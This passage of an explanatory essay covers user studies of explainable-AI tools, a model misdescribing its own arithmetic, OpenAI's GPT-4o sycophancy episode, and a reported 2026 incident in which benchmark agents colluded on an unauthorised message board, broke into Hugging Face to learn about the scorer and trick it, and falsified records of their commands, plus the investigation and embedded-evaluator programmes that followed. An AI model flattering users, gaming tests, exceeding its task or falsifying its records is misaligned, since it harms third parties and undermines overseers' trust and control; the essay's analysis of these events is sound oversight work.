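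A user therefore needs to know what a "like" does, but not the name of the algorithm. Beierling and colleagues propose finding gaps in users' understanding by comparing the concepts in experts' explanations with those in users' accounts. This is slower than asking an expert to write a manual, but it gives the expert some idea of what readers don't know.

### Thirty-six answers about an employment algorithm

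Many people can use a prepared explanation, which gives it one advantage over a conversation. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) tested a set of such explanations on a question of public policy. Austria's employment agency had commissioned a program to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. The agency put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections and never used it on real cases.

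The program used logistic regression, which adds up points for facts about a person and converts the total, *s*, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts with 0.6 points. A man gains 0.3 for an apprenticeship and loses 0.7 for being over 50 and another 0.7 for a bad knee. His total is −0.5, which gives him a 38 per cent chance. Without the knee problem, his total would be 0.2 and his chance 55 per cent. Anyone with the points and a calculator can answer such what-if questions exactly, but nobody can work through a neural network with millions of weights this way.

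The study's 43 participants had no technical knowledge of machine learning, though some were job counsellors and therefore domain experts. They received some of 36 sheets, each with a question and a short answer, and could ask for the rest. The sheets covered the data, the calculation, how counsellors would use the system, and its context, such as who was responsible for it. Twelve people worked alone and 31 in eight groups. They had to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker named Harald, including whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low and whether he could appeal.

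People working alone got an average of about 3.2 answers right, compared with 2.2 for members of groups. Several individuals calculated Harald's exact chance, while every group only estimated it. The comparison favours the individuals, though, because they had 20 minutes for the questions rather than 15, and 11 of the 12 had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. One group, mostly job trainers who knew and trusted each other, got everything right.

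The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble. One job-seeker gave up on a question, saying, "I'm too stupid for that." Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, where she understood every word but not what they meant together. The program would have scored these job-seekers, so explanations that only counsellors could follow would have failed the people with the most at stake.

The participants also voted on whether the agency should use the program, and seven of the eight groups voted against. A social counsellor who had been in favour switched to "no" after reading the weights, which favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. Two others in the group followed. In another group, three people switched from "no" to "yes". That group had concentrated on the sheets about data and paid little attention to the weights, and one member who voted "yes" admitted leaning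 towards "no".

As with toxic comments, there is no agreed right answer, but an expert can make sure voters have seen the weights. Participants requested the sheets on context most often, which suggests an engineer who explained only the calculation would leave out much of what participants wanted to know.

### Turning a question into a calculation

Few people have an XAI expert to talk to, so researchers have tried to build the chatbot that Zhang's participants thought they were using. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a system for models that work on tables of data. A user might ask a diabetes model what it would predict for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) were 10 points higher. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

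1. A language model translates the question into commands, here to select patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI and run the diabetes model.
2. A program carries out the commands. In this case, the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent.
3. The program puts the results into a ready-made sentence.

If a user asks which features matter most, the system also does part of an expert's job by choosing the explanation method. It tries several versions of LIME and SHAP, slightly alters the features each ranks highest, and picks the method whose top features change the prediction most when altered.

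Since the language model does not write the answer, it cannot invent a figure. But it can mistranslate the question, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different question. The reply restates the group it covers, so an attentive user might notice that a condition such as "over 30" was missing. The best version produced exactly the right commands for between 64 and 77 per cent of the test questions, depending on the data. For questions that combined commands in ways not found in its training data, the range was 24 to 51 per cent.

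Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard of charts and menus. They tested 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training. Everyone used both systems.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
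| Trained in machine learning: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Trained in machine learning: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The trained group did no better than the health workers with the dashboard. Thirteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but AI training evidently does not guarantee that someone will find the right menu in an unfamiliar program. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes were on two questions about the most important features, which took several steps to look up on the dashboard.

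All the questions had answers that the system could look up or calculate, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. The experiment shows that people can get facts about a model by asking in plain English, but it did not test whether they could then predict the model's behaviour or tell when it was wrong. Slack and colleagues also left out questions about how people use a system and what happens as a result, which are similar to those that most interested the Austrian participants.

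### Choosing what to ask

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested how well people could predict a model's output. Participants learned about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group could click on prepared questions and see each answer in a chat window, while the other received all the answers at once in a report. At the end, both groups had to predict, without help, the model's output for a set of people.

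The group that chose its questions predicted the model significantly better (p = 0.004), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood it, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit. Both groups had access to the same information, so the improvement probably came from having to decide what to ask, or from getting the answers in small pieces. The researchers analysed data from only 107 of the 200 people they recruited, after removing those who did not finish, rushed or failed attention checks. The result may therefore apply mainly to people willing to make an effort.

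People who improved most tended to ask first which features mattered, then what would happen if one of them changed. They asked this what-if question more often than those who improved least, yet both groups rated it the least useful. An expert might have insisted on it anyway. The pattern comes from only 15 people in each group, and those who learned more may have been more interested to begin with.

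### Conversations that make people too agreeable

A user also has to decide when not to follow a model. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each of ten applicants, participants made a decision, saw an AI system's prediction and could then change their decision. The system was correct for 70 per cent of the applicants.

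One group saw only the prediction. The other groups could also explore it through a dashboard or one of three chatbots. Two chatbots used menus, and one of these directed people to the features they had based their own decision on. The third used GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and wrote its own descriptions of the results. The table gives averages, and its last column covers cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong.

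| Help with the prediction | Final decisions correct | Final decisions that matched the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Menu chatbot, directed to the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, and a person who always copied the AI would have done better than the average in any group. Participants with explanations agreed with the AI more, but were much less able to stick to a correct answer when the AI disagreed. This problem was worst with the GPT-4 chatbot, even though participants using it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those with no explanation.

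He and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's fluent replies made the explanations seem more plausible, creating an illusion of explanatory depth. The results fit this idea but don't establish it. They added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their registered plan. A dashboard and two simple chatbots also made people more likely to agree with the AI, so fluent language is at most part of the cause.

The researchers state in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding, but their main test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the menu chatbots. People with the GPT-4 chatbot scored significantly worse on "objective feature understanding" than the other groups that received explanations. This measure compares the three features a person relied on with the ones that mattered most to the AI, so someone who knew exactly what the AI was doing but disagreed with it would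 get a low score.

These results are compatible with TalkToModel's success. A user can quickly learn from a chatbot that income mattered most to a prediction, but still has to judge whether it should have.

Even a chatbot with all the access it needs can fail to correct a mistake because nobody asks about it. Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, placed a GPT-4 chatbot beside a simulation in which cartoon cats learn to dodge falling hotdogs. The chatbot could receive the simulation's source code when a question called for it. The reset button restored the default settings and restarted the simulation, but one pair of users decided that it locked in the settings they had chosen and built a careful routine around it. Other users pressed the arrow keys and concluded that they were training the cats.

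These are selected observations, so they don't show how common such mistakes were. But a human expert watching the screen could have pointed out the error without waiting for a question. To do the same, a chatbot would need to see what the user was doing and recognise the false belief behind it.

More recent studies have begun to look at these problems separately. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) is about people who read more into an explanation than it can support. In its interviews, participants saw three explanations of an AI system's score for one applicant, then predicted another applicant's score. They then got more information from a dashboard and then a chatbot, so the researchers could see whether either corrected the misunderstanding. Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, study whether a language model's description of an XAI chart changes how well people feel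 they understand the AI system and how much they trust it.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compares a language-model chatbot with a fixed set of questions and answers on objective measures, including whether people can identify a model's weaknesses. It concludes that whether the chatbot helps more is still an open question, particularly when the alternative is well designed.

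### Asking a model about itself

In all these experiments, a person or program explained a separate system. Users can also ask a language model to explain its own answer. The model writes that explanation the same way it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a simple example. Its researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and traced how the model's internal features affected one another as it did so. They found that the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9,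 carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had probably learned that description from people's explanations of arithmetic, and learned its own method separately, from practice at getting sums right.

A user could not tell from the answer which method the model used, because both give 95. A wrong answer might not help either, since 85 could come from forgetting to carry the 1 in the school method or from combining the correct last digit with an estimate that is too low. Mistakes on sums with nothing to carry are more informative. If the model sometimes answered 76 to 32 + 54, a poor estimate could explain the mistake, but a forgotten carry could not. A patient user with no AI training could collect such mistakes as some evidence against the model's account, provided the model makes them.

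An AI expert who can see and change the internal features has a much better test. Suppose she keeps the model's estimate for 36 + 59 but replaces the signal for the last digits, 6 and 9, with the signal for 6 and 0. If the model used the school method, it would have nothing to carry and would answer 86. If it used the method Anthropic described, it would combine the estimate of about 95 with a last digit of 6 and answer 96. Without access to the internals, the expert would have to go back to collecting mistakes, though she might think sooner of trying sums with nothing to carry.

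The example does not show how often models misdescribe themselves, and a wrong account can still be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether people can predict a model's answers to altered versions of questions. It covers reasons the model writes before answering and reasons it adds afterwards. The 28 volunteers were students, and only two reported in-depth knowledge of explainable AI (XAI). A test like this can show whether self-explanations help users, but not whether the explanations are true. For example, someone who wrongly believed that Claude adds by carrying the 1 would still correctly predict its answer to almost any small sum.

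## Two incidents explained from the developer's records

To check how Claude adds two numbers, an AI expert has to see and change the model's internals. Other explanations depend on a developer's training records or on logs of what its systems did. OpenAI has published two explanations of this kind, one about a 2025 update that caused ChatGPT to flatter people, and one about a 2026 incident in which some of the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems.

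### A chatbot that praised everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it agreed with them about all kinds of things, even where a digital assistant should have objected, as MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported. AI researchers call this sycophancy. On OpenAI's forum, the writer of *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

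These users had given a good account of what the model was doing. OpenAI later described the same fault, adding that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The cause was harder to find. MacStories pointed its readers to the bloggers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick, who had collected examples and a change in the system prompt that might be responsible. This was a sensible guess, because a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. Testing it would mean running both the old and the updated model with both the old and the new prompt, to see whether the flattery came from the model or the prompt, but ChatGPT users could not choose the model version or the system prompt. The forum writer called the flattery manipulation and asked when users would learn what had changed between versions.

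OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The edit is weak evidence about the cause, because an instruction to stop flattering people could reduce the flattery even if training had produced it.

### What the testers had noticed

OpenAI's staff had come close to spotting the problem before the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that experienced model designers talk to each new version, and some of them had said that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The few users who had tried the update seemed to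 like it, so OpenAI released it.

The testers knew the models well and had far more access than any user, yet within days the public described the fault more clearly. One reason may be that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who asked it about their business plans, quarrels and health worries and could compare its replies online. A single warm reply can seem pleasant, and the fault becomes obvious only when a terrible idea gets the same praise as a good one.

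### The training changes that OpenAI named

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, described how the company trains the model, including reinforcement learning in which several reward signals rate the model's responses. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information about a user between conversations.

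Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To use invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance 2 points towards flattery. If engineers test the changes separately, the honest reply still scores 1 point higher. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores 1 point higher, and training starts to favour it.

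OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

No outsider, expert or not, could have confirmed this. An AI expert might well have suspected the feedback buttons, since people often prefer agreeable answers. She could have trained an openly available model on similar ratings to see whether it became more flattering. If it did, that would show that such a signal can cause sycophancy, but not that it did so here, since she would not know how much weight OpenAI had given it or what else had changed.

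The direct test is to train several versions of the model, each without one of the changes, and compare how much they flatter people. Only OpenAI had the data, reward signals and earlier model needed to do this. Neither of its posts reports such an experiment, so readers could judge whether the explanation was plausible but had to take its accuracy on trust. This was true even of the second, more detailed post, which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

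### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Without being asked to, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, at least a week after its agents' first problematic behaviour, OpenAI found that they were probably responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In a forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face's records could show what the intruders did on its systems, but the intruders' instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

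In July, OpenAI gave the first public explanation of the agents' motive, reporting that they were trying to steal solutions to the test.

On 28 July, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate about this one. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI released its own report the same day, partly informed by their work. The three researchers had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

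### The records METR saw

About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators the board's contents, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

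At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could learn little about agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out that its records were incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied a larger set. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

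Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search and summarise the records. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI for this work.

### How METR inferred the agents' motives

For the hour when most agents joined the attack, the analysis model read 100 transcripts and labelled the reasons it found in them. An agent could have several. The model found an interest in the scorer, the program that marked the tasks, in 97 transcripts; an interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts in 89; a wish for shared infrastructure or login details in 66; and a wish to help other agents in 21. It chose learning about the scorer as the main reason for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other attempts for roughly 30. The investigators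 did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they thought it was often unclear which of these two reasons applied.

They had other evidence too. Within hours of setting up their main board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But the agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they did not expect the answers alone to be enough. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board was about finding ways around this check. An agent that already has the answer but expects to fail the check has more use for information about the scorer than for another copy of the answer.

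OpenAI had never set up the check. The agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the answers they already had. Someone with only the transcripts would have learned what the agents expected but not that they were wrong, and someone who saw only Hugging Face's servers would naturally have suspected a theft of answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the joint report, also says the most common reason was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it.

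Stated reasons alone are weak evidence, as Claude's account of its own arithmetic showed. The reasons these agents gave are somewhat better evidence because the agents wrote them before acting. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning. METR adds that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which makes a model less likely to learn to write whatever earns a reward. This does not prove that the written reasons produced the actions, but the reasons fit what the agents had been working on for days.

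### How far the investigators trusted their findings

At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what commands returned. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators also looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

They had more doubts about their analysis model. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive.

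GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident and made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but was not confident it would have caught them. This matters most for one of the seven questions, whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The model found many attempts to get past automated checks but only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. An investigator would normally want someone who had not taken part to look for those signs.

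METR was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also argued that nobody could have done this work without AI help in the time available.

### What they could not determine

Almost all the other agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so the investigators could not test how it would have behaved in other circumstances. They thought that impossible tasks had contributed to the behaviour. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the required way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Running the same model again without the impossible tasks would test this explanation directly.

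They also could not say how training had produced agents that behaved like this. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments on the message board. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI did not cover this explanation, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI also removed some details from the published report about how it had trained and used the research model.

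METR could therefore say what the agents seemed to be trying to get from Hugging Face, but not why they would break in to get it. Many had written that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Anyone can understand that reasoning, but to find out whether training had rewarded it, somebody would have to search the training data for similar cases.

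### The same experts with different records

| Question | Evidence needed | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with GPT-4o's replies? | The replies | Everyone who used it |
| Why did it start to flatter people? | Versions trained with and without each change | Only OpenAI could make them |
| What did the intruders do at Hugging Face? | Records from its servers | Hugging Face |
| What were the agents trying to achieve? | Messages, transcripts, how OpenAI scored the tasks | OpenAI, and METR and Redwood for six days |
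| Why were they willing to attack? | Training data, the model itself, retrained versions | OpenAI |

METR's staff knew as much about AI when they proposed an investigation on 28 July as they did a month later. By then, however, they had seen the messages and transcripts, and could replace a plausible motive with a better-supported one. Access alone was not enough. OpenAI was still working through the same records when it reported that its agents wanted to steal solutions. Earlier, its testers had been able to examine GPT-4o for as long as they liked but had not identified the flattery.

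Ordinary users could see the flattery themselves, and a patient reader without AI training could have learned a lot from a few dozen of the transcripts. Training mattered more for judging whether those transcripts were typical, whether the agents had altered them and how far to trust the program that summarised them.

### The case for letting outsiders in

METR could only ask OpenAI for records, whereas the American road-safety agency can demand them from Tesla. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to the company. The investigators stood by their conclusions but wrote that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting decisions. They also wrote that OpenAI had removed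 nothing important to those conclusions except where the report said so.

The Decoder reports that, for a full investigation, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It would also like them to retrain models without parts of that data. Confirming why GPT-4o flattered people would require similar retraining.

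Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with the same access as its employees. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

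Developers worry that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take information to rivals, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. These are real concerns, particularly if the same organisation works inside several competing companies. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones that explain the model's behaviour.

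### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that also committed them to independent outside auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the accord is voluntary.

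Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, which include a lower tier of access for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
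|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Internal systems, with access roughly like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo, six people for four months | Whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's controls, and whether they have tried | Restrictions on using what employees say |
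| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | That run only, in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Tests of alignment after initial training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Two of the OpenAI projects address matters these incidents left open. Apollo will see training data and versions of models saved during training, and could look for the kind of cause that METR was not allowed to investigate in August. Transluce is now reviewing OpenAI's tests, and a similar review in April 2025 might have shown that none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

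Critics say that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that they lack an employee's access.

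The companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture for one of its evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

Publication rules affect what the public can learn about causes. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stricter about interviews. If an engineer tells Apollo that a certain reward taught a model to cheat, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
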